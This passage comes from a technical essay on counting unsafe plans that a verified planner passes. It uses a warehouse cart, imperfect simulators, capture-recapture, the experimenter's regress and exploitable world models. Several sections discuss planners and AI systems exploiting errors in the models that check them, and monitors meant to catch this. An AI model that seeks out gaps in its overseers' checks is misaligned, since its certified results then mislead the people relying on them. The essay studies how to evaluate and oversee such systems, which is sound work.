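| 2% | 0.8 | 0.70 | 142 runs | 195 runs |
| 0.2% | 0.8 | 0.33 | 19 runs | 112 runs |

The benefit almost disappears when R misses most of the unsafe plans. It also shrinks when unsafe plans are rare, even if R's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. When only 2 plans in 1,000 are unsafe, nearly all the physical verdicts are identical, so R has little variation to explain, and its 10 false alarms add noise.

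The weight in the last row is also optimistic. If 0.2% of plans are unsafe, there is an 82% chance that none of the 100 physical runs fails. In that case, the experimenter has no data on how R's verdicts relate to real failures and can report only an upper bound of about 3/n from the physical runs.

R modestly reduces the number of physical runs needed to compare planners. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20 and 60 unsafe plans per 1,000, an experimenter would need about 370 physical runs of each planner without R and about 310 with it, using the original method.

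### What paired tests saved on a robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this approach, which they call SureSim, on a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They paired each physical trial with a simulation of the same object in the same starting position, and also simulated up to about 2,100 objects that had no physical counterpart.

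They tested two policies. One was a diffusion policy they trained from scratch on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model they fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object into a box. A trial scored 1 for complete success, with partial credit for steps such as grasping the object. Each estimate used 60 paired evaluations.

| Policy | Average real score | Correlation with simulation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Physical trials saved |
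|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

Judging by the variances, simulation could reduce the number of physical trials for the diffusion policy by almost half. The actual reduction was smaller, probably because Badithela and colleagues used wider confidence intervals that are guaranteed to be valid for small samples.

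The tests with the easier positions most closely resemble a safety count because the robot almost never failed. In these tests, the simulator could not predict the few imperfect results, and its errors varied more than the real scores did. A planner whose plans rarely fail is likely to cause the same problem, although these experiments measured task success rather than safety.

More simulation does not overcome this. Badithela and colleagues increased the number of simulated trials to 50,000 by reusing objects, but SureSim's intervals had stopped shrinking by 5,000. The remaining uncertainty was about the simulator's errors, and only more paired trials can reduce it. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) criticizes similar methods for the same reason. Simulated data keep getting easier to produce, but real data are still scarce, so estimates of real performance do not improve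 in proportion.

Matching every physical trial with a simulation is also laborious. *X4Val* (2026) trains a neural network on a few real results and plentiful data from other sources, which need not be paired with the real trials. The network's predictions then take the place of R's verdicts. One of its case studies uses data from earlier versions of a policy to narrow the confidence interval for the current one. Reusing a weak planner's results this way is safer than applying its error rates to a strong planner, because real results from the current policy still correct the estimate. If the old data are misleading, the interval will be wider, but the estimate should not be biased.

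### What logged data can and cannot support

A company that operates carts already has records of past drives. They are much cheaper than new tests, but they may contain few actions like those a strong planner would choose. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, use a bound that shows how much this matters. Their world models generate a video of what each action would lead to, and the planner favors actions with good predicted outcomes. Regret is the average score that the planner loses compared with always taking the best available action. The bound is

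regret ≤ ε × ‖α\* − α‖ + predicted shortfall.

Here ε measures the error in the model's predicted scores on logged data. For each action, α is how often the planner takes it divided by how often it appears in the logs, and α\* is the same ratio for a planner that always takes the best action. The double bars denote the root-mean-square over the logged data. The predicted shortfall is the model's score for the best action minus its score for the planner's actions, and it is never positive if the planner always takes the action the model rates highest.

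Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.02, and the cart drove slowly in 99% of the logs and fast in 1%. The planner always drives fast, although driving slowly is best. The factor ‖α\* − α‖ is then about 10, so the planner may lose up to 0.2. If only one drive in 10,000 was fast, the factor is about 100 and the bound is 2, which is useless because scores can differ by at most 1. If the logs contain no fast drives, there is no bound.

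Nobody knows the best action in advance, so Kim and colleagues compare the planner with each fixed action. They subtract an allowance for model error and poor coverage from the planner's predicted advantage, and certify the model if no fixed action could beat the planner by more than a set tolerance. This certificate is a statistical estimate, unlike a verifier's proof. They call the full method CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore) because it also recommends how to improve a model that fails.

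In a simulated task where a robot pushes blocks across a table, 22% of decisions passed a version of this test for single decisions. On a scale where 0 is the best action and 1 is a random one, their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Selecting the same share of decisions by how closely the generated video matched the real one gave a regret of 0.49, higher than that of the decisions left out.

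Kim and colleagues also varied how often the logs departed from a default action. The share of decisions that passed fell from 37% when 25% of the logged clips departed from the default to 4% when only 0.5% did. At 0.5%, letting the planner consider more than 16 candidate actions no longer reduced its regret. Adding 300 clips of the missing actions lowered regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 clips of the usual kind lowered it only to 0.38.

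Regret usually measures performance, but it could measure safety if a safe outcome scored 1 and a violation scored 0. The bound would then limit how many more violations the planner causes than the best available actions would, but it would still depend on how well the logs cover the planner's choices. A random sample of the planner's own plans avoids this problem, because it contains each kind of plan about as often as the planner produces it.

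### Several references without any physical truth

Sometimes nobody can carry out any of the plans, and the experimenter must rely on several imperfect references. Medical statisticians use latent-class models to estimate the accuracy of tests when nobody knows who is ill. "Latent class" refers to the hidden group, ill or healthy, that each person belongs to.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if both are used on two populations with different rates of the disease. There are six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of ill people in each population. Two tests have four possible combinations of results, whose shares add up to 1, so each population gives three independent equations, for a total of six.

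Their example applied two tuberculosis skin tests to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. In a separate group of 362 patients with confirmed tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. With a weak planner's certified plans as one population and a strong planner's as the other, this assumption fails if R's sensitivity drops with harder search, say from 0.8 to 0.3.

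The method also assumes that the tests err independently once we know whether a person is ill, which Hui and Walter consider reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that this assumption often fails, because tests may measure the same thing or may all be better at detecting severe cases. Similarly, most references would detect a cart that slides five meters too far but might miss one that slides five centimeters too far.

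With three references, one set of plans is enough, since there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers. However, a perfect fit to the data does not show that the answer is right. Suppose 40 of 1,000 plans are unsafe, and each of three references independently catches half of them without raising any false alarms. On average, each of the seven combinations of verdicts with at least one flag contains five plans, and all three references miss another five unsafe plans. The model correctly estimates 40 unsafe plans. Now suppose 20 of the other plans are also unsafe because of spilled oil, which all three references omit. The verdicts do not change, so the model fits just as well and still estimates 40, although the true number is 60.

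Albert and Dodd (2004) describe this problem in general in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*. If the model is wrong about how the tests' errors depend on each other, its estimates can be biased, and with few tests the usual checks may not distinguish a right model from a wrong one. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, their follow-up work found that true results for even a small percentage of cases make the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. For plans, getting true results would mean physically running a few of them.

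### Estimating how many unsafe plans every reference missed

Ecologists count fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. This is called capture–recapture, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases are missing from two lists. With two references, A and B, the estimated number of unsafe plans is

(number caught by A × number caught by B) / number caught by both.

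Suppose 60 plans are unsafe. A catches 30 of them, B catches 20, and 10 of the plans A catches are also among B's 20. A therefore caught half of B's plans. If A also caught half of all the unsafe plans, the total is 30 × 20/10 = 60. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, which uses this formula, lists the conditions it requires, including that the sources are independent and that every case has the same chance of appearing in a given source.

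False alarms also have to be removed first. If A and B each flag nine safe plans, with none in common, the estimate rises to 39 × 29/10, or about 113.

Errors that A and B share lower the estimate instead. If they still catch 30 and 20 plans but have 15 in common, the estimate falls to 40. If B catches only plans that A also catches, it falls to 30. The undercount is worse when neither can detect some kind of failure. Suppose 18 of the 60 plans fail because of ice and 42 because of oil, which both references omit. A catches 12 of the ice failures, B catches 9, and 6 of these are the same plans. The estimate is 12 × 9/6 = 18, which is correct for ice but leaves out all 42 oil failures.

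The estimate can be too high when the references are better at detecting different kinds of unsafe plans. Suppose A detects 12 of the icy plans and 7 of the oily ones, while B detects 3 and 30. They have only 7 plans in common, so the estimate is 19 × 33/7, or about 90. Choosing references that differ as much as possible helps find unsafe plans but can make this formula less accurate.

Two references are not enough to show whether the estimate is too high or too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which discusses the same problem for registers of deaths at work, quotes a warning that nobody can test the independence assumption directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because assessing the dependence between two requires a third. But a third reference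 that also omits oil would not reveal the missing plans.

A random sample solves the problem of dependence. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) proposes adding a small random sample to a voluntary testing program, and *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) calls this an "anchor stream." The formula's independence condition then holds by design, because a person's chance of entering the sample does not depend on whether the voluntary program has already found them.

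For the strong planner, the anchor would be 100 plans that the experimenter picks at random and runs physically. Suppose physical tests have confirmed that 18 of the plans R flagged are unsafe, and the random sample contains 6 unsafe plans, 2 of which R had flagged. The estimated total is then 18 × 6/2 = 54 unsafe plans. This estimate is valid whether R misses plans because of ice, oil or something nobody has thought of, provided the failure also occurs on the testbed. But it rests on very few failures. If R had flagged one of the six, the estimate would be 108, and if it had flagged three, 36.

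## Whether a better reference closes the gap or moves it

All the corrected counts for the strong planner depend on physical runs, and the testbed may differ from the warehouse. A skeptic can extend this worry into a general argument against counting unsafe plans:

1. V may be wrong about the world, so the count needs a reference, R.
2. R also depends on assumptions about the world, and some of those may be wrong.
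3. To learn how many unsafe plans R misses, someone has to know which plans are unsafe, and that takes a further reference.
4. The further reference depends on assumptions too. Only W itself does not, and nobody wants to carry out unsafe plans there.

This is a regress argument. If it is right, a better R would only move the gap from between V and W to between R and W. An experimenter would then have to keep adding references forever or stop at one that nobody has checked.

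Earth scientists had this argument about models of groundwater and nuclear waste sites. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can prove such a model true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, where the premises include everything that affects the conclusion. A model of a natural system always needs inputs that are only partly known, and the measurements used to test it also involve assumptions.

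They also point out that a model that fails to reproduce an observation must have something wrong in it, but a model that succeeds may still be wrong, because two errors can cancel out. Suppose the cart's real brakes respond after 0.1 seconds and then slow it at 4 m/s², while R has a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s². From 4 m/s, both the real cart and the simulated one stop after exactly 2.4 meters, so a test at that speed would confirm R. From 6 m/s, R predicts 4.8 meters, but the real cart needs 5.1, so if the obstacle is 5 meters away, R passes a plan that ends in a collision.

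Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, in several cases because modelers had fitted them to records too short to cover the natural range of conditions.

Critics of formal verification for AI raise the same problem. They argue that proofs are about symbols, and that any model connecting those symbols to a physical machine is an approximation. Engineers used formal methods to check software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but they had no proof that the lander would land safely. This criticism applies more to certificates than to counts, because a count is only an estimate of how often certificates fail and can be useful without being exact. Oreskes and colleagues similarly think that observations confirm a model to a degree, and that more varied observations confirm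 it more strongly.

### Checking a detector without a known signal

The sociologist Harry Collins noticed a similar circle in 1972, while interviewing physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He had previously studied laboratories building a new type of laser. Collins (2010) recalls in *My Eureka Moment* that it was easy to tell whether one of those lasers worked, because its beam made concrete smoke. The gravitational-wave detectors had no such test. When one of them found nothing, either there were no detectable waves or the detector was broken, and physicists disagreed about which.

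Collins called this the experimenter's regress. Franklin (1999) summarizes it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*: a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus produces, and a good apparatus is one that produces the correct outcome. Similarly, if the reference R flags no plans, the plans may be safe, or R may be unable to recognize the unsafe ones.

Franklin's answer is to calibrate the instrument by testing it on something known. Perovic (2017) reports in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* that Franklin considers this a reasonable way to validate results independently of how people interpret them. Collins replies that calibration alone is not enough, and that only agreement from outside the experiment breaks the circle.

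For a count, both have a point. Suppose an experimenter gives R 50 plans that cross known ice, and R flags 45. This shows that R is not broken, and the experimenter can learn it without knowing how many other plans are unsafe. But the test gives little evidence of how well R handles oil. To extend the result to unknown hazards, the experimenter has to assume that R handles them about as well as it handles ice. A crash on a testbed is closer to Collins's smoking concrete, since people can agree that it happened without agreeing about R.

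### Every imperfect model misranks some policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formalizes part of the regress. It calls two models exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one model scores the first strictly higher and the other scores the second strictly higher. The definition does not require either model to be the truth, so it applies to any two of V, W and R.

The paper proves that two models are always exploitable under these conditions:

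- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Neither model gives every policy the same score.
- The models do not rank all policies identically.
- The set of policies contains an "open" subset. Roughly, this means that it includes some policy that chooses its actions at random, along with every policy whose probabilities differ from that one's by a small enough amount.

For example, suppose a policy for the cart has two adjustable probabilities, one for taking the short route and one for driving at the higher speed. In R, raising the first by one percentage point adds 2 to the score, and raising the second by one point adds 1. In W, each change adds 1, so each change raises the score in both models. But if the planner raises the first probability by two points and lowers the second by three, the score rises by 1 in R and falls by 1 in W.

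R and W can avoid such reversals only if they value every trade-off in the same proportion, in which case, the paper proves, they rank all policies identically. Limiting the planner to good policies does not help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies that score within any fixed margin of the best. Replacing V with a better but still imperfect R will therefore not eliminate reversals, so the regress argument is correct on this point.

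The theorem does not cover a planner that chooses from a fixed list, such as 200 routes at set speeds. With such a list, reversals may or may not occur. The paper describes a task with three policies that every possible model ranks the same way, because one always earns the full reward, one never earns any, and the third always falls in between. The paper does not establish in general which finite lists rule out reversals. It also leaves continuous states and actions to future work, so for the cart, the theorem strictly applies only to a version with rounded positions and speeds.

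A reversal doesn't have to matter, either. V might rank one policy above another whose route is a hundredth of a second faster. Both policies might satisfy the safety specification, and the planner might never evaluate either.

V and W can also rank all policies identically while unsafe plans pass verification against V. Suppose every plan is twice as likely to fail in W as in V, and the score depends only on the chance of failure. Every policy then ranks the same in both models. But if the specification allows a failure rate of 0.1%, a plan that fails 0.08% of the time in V will pass, although it fails 0.16% of the time in W. The count of unsafe plans that pass can therefore be above zero even if V is unexploitable in the paper's sense.

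### How much a more accurate model helps

The paper also limits how large the reversals can be. It calls two models ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε, where every step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The error δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities the models give to any event when predicting a single step.

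How far ahead the planner looks also matters. If it multiplies rewards by γ for each further step into the future, its effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. No reversal can exceed ε on both sides if the horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a tolerance of ε = 1, the most that a single step can earn, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. If the cart makes ten decisions per second, these horizons last about one second and ten seconds. Making the model a hundred times more accurate makes the safe horizon about nine times longer.

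The improvement looks larger if the horizon stays the same. At 101 steps, where the highest possible score is 101, the bound used in the proof allows reversals of up to 50.5 with an error of 0.01, but only up to 1 with an error of 0.0001. A better model can therefore shrink the gap a great deal, though some reversals remain.

δ is the worst-case error, so a single patch of ice can raise it to its maximum. On unrecorded ice, V predicts that the cart will lose 0.4 m/s in a tenth of a second, but it loses only 0.1. Because V rules out what actually happens, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 2 steps, however accurate V is elsewhere. An R that includes the ice but omits spilled oil has the same problem. Even predicting 0.40 when the truth is 0.39 gives a δ of 1 if both models predict a single exact outcome.

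Using the formula requires knowing how wrong R could be everywhere the planner might go, and the regress implies that nobody knows this. The formula shows how much a better reference could help, but not that a particular R has helped that much.

### What an imperfect reference can still establish

One reply to the regress is that a confirmed failure counts even if R has errors. If physical runs confirm that 18 of the strong planner's flagged plans are unsafe, then at least 18 of its plans fail on the testbed. R's errors cannot change this, because R only helped choose which plans to run. Whether the result applies to the warehouse still depends on how closely the testbed resembles it.

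Such a lower bound is enough to show that certificates sometimes fail, but it is much less useful for comparing planners. In the earlier example, the lower bounds for the weak and strong planners would be 16 and 18, even though the number of unsafe plans triples. A lower bound of zero is true of any planner, so it provides no reassurance by itself.

Another reply is that errors in R are usually less dangerous than errors in V, because the planner searched for plans that score well in V. If R underestimates the stopping distance on ramps, that error does not make the planner more likely to choose ramps, so it affects the planner's plans about as often as plans from any other source. Ligot and Birattari's swarm experiments support this, since their second simulator predicted better only while nobody had optimized controllers against it.

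This weakens the regress, because R can make mistakes as long as they are unrelated to what makes a plan attractive to the planner. Errors that V and R share, such as the missing oil, do not meet this condition.

The planner also has to be separate from R throughout its development. A planner that never queries R during the experiment may have trained in an earlier version of R, or in a public simulator that uses the same tire model. A planner that includes a language model may have learned from the simulator's published code. The experimenter should check the planner's training history as well as its access during the test.

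### Improving thermometers without knowing the true temperature

Scientists faced a similar regress when they developed thermometers. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, compares thermometers filled with three liquids, each marked 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. To decide which liquid expands evenly with temperature, scientists would already need a thermometer to measure the temperature.

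In the 19th century, Henri Victor Regnault made progress by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This agreement was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it did not prove that they were correct.

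An experimenter can test a type of reference the same way. Suppose five teams each build a simulator of the warehouse from the same measurements and use it to judge the same 1,000 plans. If their counts of unsafe plans range from 15 to 70, the experimenter can conclude that a single simulator of this type is unreliable without knowing the true count. If the counts range from 25 to 28, the simulators pass the test, but the counts could still be wrong because all five simulators may omit the oil.

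Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) discusses Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, which is a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin estimated it from the random motion of small particles suspended in a fluid. Robert Millikan's measurements of charged oil drops gave a similar value, although in his experiment that motion was only a source of noise. The two methods relied on different assumptions, so it would be hard to explain their agreement by an error in either.

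Philosophers disagree about what such progress means. Chang argues that later thermometers improved on earlier ones by standards such as consistency and precision, but that we cannot say they got closer to the truth. Isaac thinks that converging measurements reveal stable features of the world, even if the theories behind them turn out to be wrong. Someone counting unsafe plans needs something like Isaac's view, because a consistent count is useless if it is unrelated to real crashes.

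Counting unsafe plans is easier than measuring temperature in one way, because a crash is easier to recognize than a true temperature. But if engineers let a planner keep trying until it finds plans that pass both V and R, they are in effect searching for unsafe plans that both miss, whereas nobody was searching for rooms in which every thermometer would agree on the wrong temperature. Agreement between references is therefore weaker evidence for plans selected using those references.

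### Conservative models and monitoring

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI expect V to contain errors and propose ways to handle them. Skalse, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the example of a chess-playing AI. Engineers could verify that, according to a learned model of the game, the AI cannot lose within a certain number of moves. The model would probably contain errors, and the AI might be exploiting them, so the engineers could also monitor the model's predictions during play and stop the AI if one is wrong.

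Monitoring avoids the regress in one respect, because it compares V directly with W, but it can detect an error too late. Suppose the cart starts braking on unrecorded ice at 4 m/s, and the monitor detects the problem a tenth of a second later. The cart is then about 2.6 meters from the obstacle and needs about 7.6 meters to stop. Briefly testing the brakes ten meters before the obstacle would give enough warning, but only if the ice extends that far back. Monitoring works best when V's errors show up before they become dangerous, as they often would in chess.

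Proponents also suggest making V conservative. This does not end the regress, because someone still has to check that V's range is wide enough. But that claim is easier to test than accuracy, since a single run outside the range refutes it.

In an online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, one critic replies that being conservative does not gain much, because the hard part is building a model that predicts the world at all, such as one that must distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw. Engineers can be cautious about the cart by assuming weaker brakes, but code has no obvious quantity to adjust, and a model that treats all unfamiliar code as dangerous would block almost everything. The count of unsafe certified plans would then be near zero because V certifies hardly any plans. Experimenters should therefore report how many plans V certifies,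 how useful those plans are, and how many turn out to be unsafe.

### How using a reference moves the gap

The regress is most convincing when engineers use R to improve the system and then again to measure the improvement. In the earlier example, R catches the strong planner's 18 unsafe plans that fail because of ice but misses the 42 that fail because of oil. Suppose the engineers then add the ice to V and ask the planner for new plans.

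R now finds no unsafe plans, because V contains all the information in R. If the planner replaces the 18 icy plans with safe ones, 42 unsafe plans remain. If it replaces them with other fast plans that cross the oil, there are still 60. R's count is zero in both cases, so it cannot show whether the repair helped.

The same thing happens if engineers leave V alone and use R to filter plans. Suppose 6% of a planner's certified plans are unsafe, and R has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99. Only about 1.3% of the plans that R passes are unsafe, so the filter is well worth having. But if R gives the same verdict every time, running it again on those plans will find none of them unsafe. Plans must now satisfy both V and R, and the two together cannot be used to count the unsafe plans they pass, just as V alone could not.

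Engineers can also overfit to R without learning anything about the world from it. Suppose R is perfect and the engineers test each version of the system on the same 1,000 delivery tasks, ten in each of 100 aisles. A setting for each aisle determines which side the cart keeps to. The setting changes the individual plans, but 6% of plans are unsafe whichever side is chosen. The engineers try both settings in every aisle and keep whichever gives fewer unsafe plans.

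On average, the count falls from 60 to about 23, although the system is no safer. On 1,000 new tasks, the count would be about 60 again. Combining 100 lucky results into one system, as the engineers did, is much more misleading than choosing the luckiest of 100 complete systems, which would lower the count only to about 41.

Statisticians call this the problem of adaptive data analysis, because later questions depend on earlier answers. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied it in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015). The number of questions that plain averages over n data points can answer accurately grows exponentially with n if the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, but only in proportion to n if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. Dwork and colleagues showed that adding carefully chosen noise to the answers can in principle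 restore the exponential growth.

New tasks would expose the overfitting in the aisles but not the oil missing from R, because R would also pass new plans that cross the oil. An experimenter therefore needs new tasks to correct for repeated testing, and a different reference to find hazards that R omits.

### Keeping a reference useful

The simplest way to protect R is to have someone outside the engineering team run it, keep its code and its verdicts on individual plans from the people who build V and the planner, and record every use. Even a total count of failed plans reveals something, but much less than a list of which ones failed.

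Limiting the number and detail of the answers also helps. If the engineers learn only whether the count is below a preset limit, ten of these yes-or-no answers can lead them to at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different final systems. A statistician can allow for this by treating the final result as the best of 1,024. If the engineers instead see 1,000 individual verdicts per test, there are far too many possibilities for this correction to be useful.

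Dwork and colleagues also proposed a way to reuse sealed data. The engineers work freely with an open set of cases, and a program compares each result with the result on a sealed set. If the two are close, the program returns only the open result. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the sealed result with noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The engineers can ask many questions as long as they are not overfitting. In the aisle example, the sealed tasks would give a count near 60 when the open tasks gave 23, and the engineers would learn that their improvement was not real.

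Finally, the experimenter should keep one reference unused until V, the planner and the counting rules are all final. This could be a random sample of plans to run on the physical testbed, or a model that nobody has consulted. If engineers use the final result to repair the system, they need another unused reference to evaluate the repaired version. Oreskes and colleagues describe this mistake in groundwater modeling. Modelers split their data into one part for calibration and one for "verification", but their models almost always needed further adjustment in the second stage, so the second part became calibration data too.

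Sealing R can delay safety repairs. If R shows that carts in daily use are driving onto ice, nobody should leave the ice out of V to protect an experiment. It is better to plan on replacing references. The experimenter can finish the count, give the engineers all of R's findings, and then stop using R to measure progress. A project that expects three rounds of repairs should plan for at least four references.

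Whether replacing one reference with another is worthwhile depends on whether the new assumption is easier to test than the old one.

| Reference | Assumption it removes | Assumption it adds | How to test the new assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gap | That R judges plans correctly | That planners exploit real gaps as they do planted ones | Plant gaps of several kinds and rarities, including errors that engineers found in real models after accidents |
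| Higher-fidelity simulator | That the effects V simplifies, such as tire heating, do not matter | That the simulator is accurate for the plans this planner chooses | Run a random sample of the strongest planner's plans physically |
| Held-out model | That V's data and sources are complete | That the two models miss different unsafe plans | Count the misses they share on plans already known to be unsafe |
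| Physical testbed | That a set of equations describes the machine correctly | That the testbed matches the warehouse in everything the specification depends on | Vary the floor, sensors, load and run length, and compare ordinary runs with warehouse records |
| R's verdicts corrected with physical runs | That R's error rates are already known | That the physical runs are a random sample of the same planner's plans | Audit how the experimenter selected the plans, and repeat with a new sample |
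| Monitoring during use | That test conditions match the warehouse | That V's errors become visible in time to stop safely | Create a known mismatch in a controlled area and measure how long the cart takes to stop |
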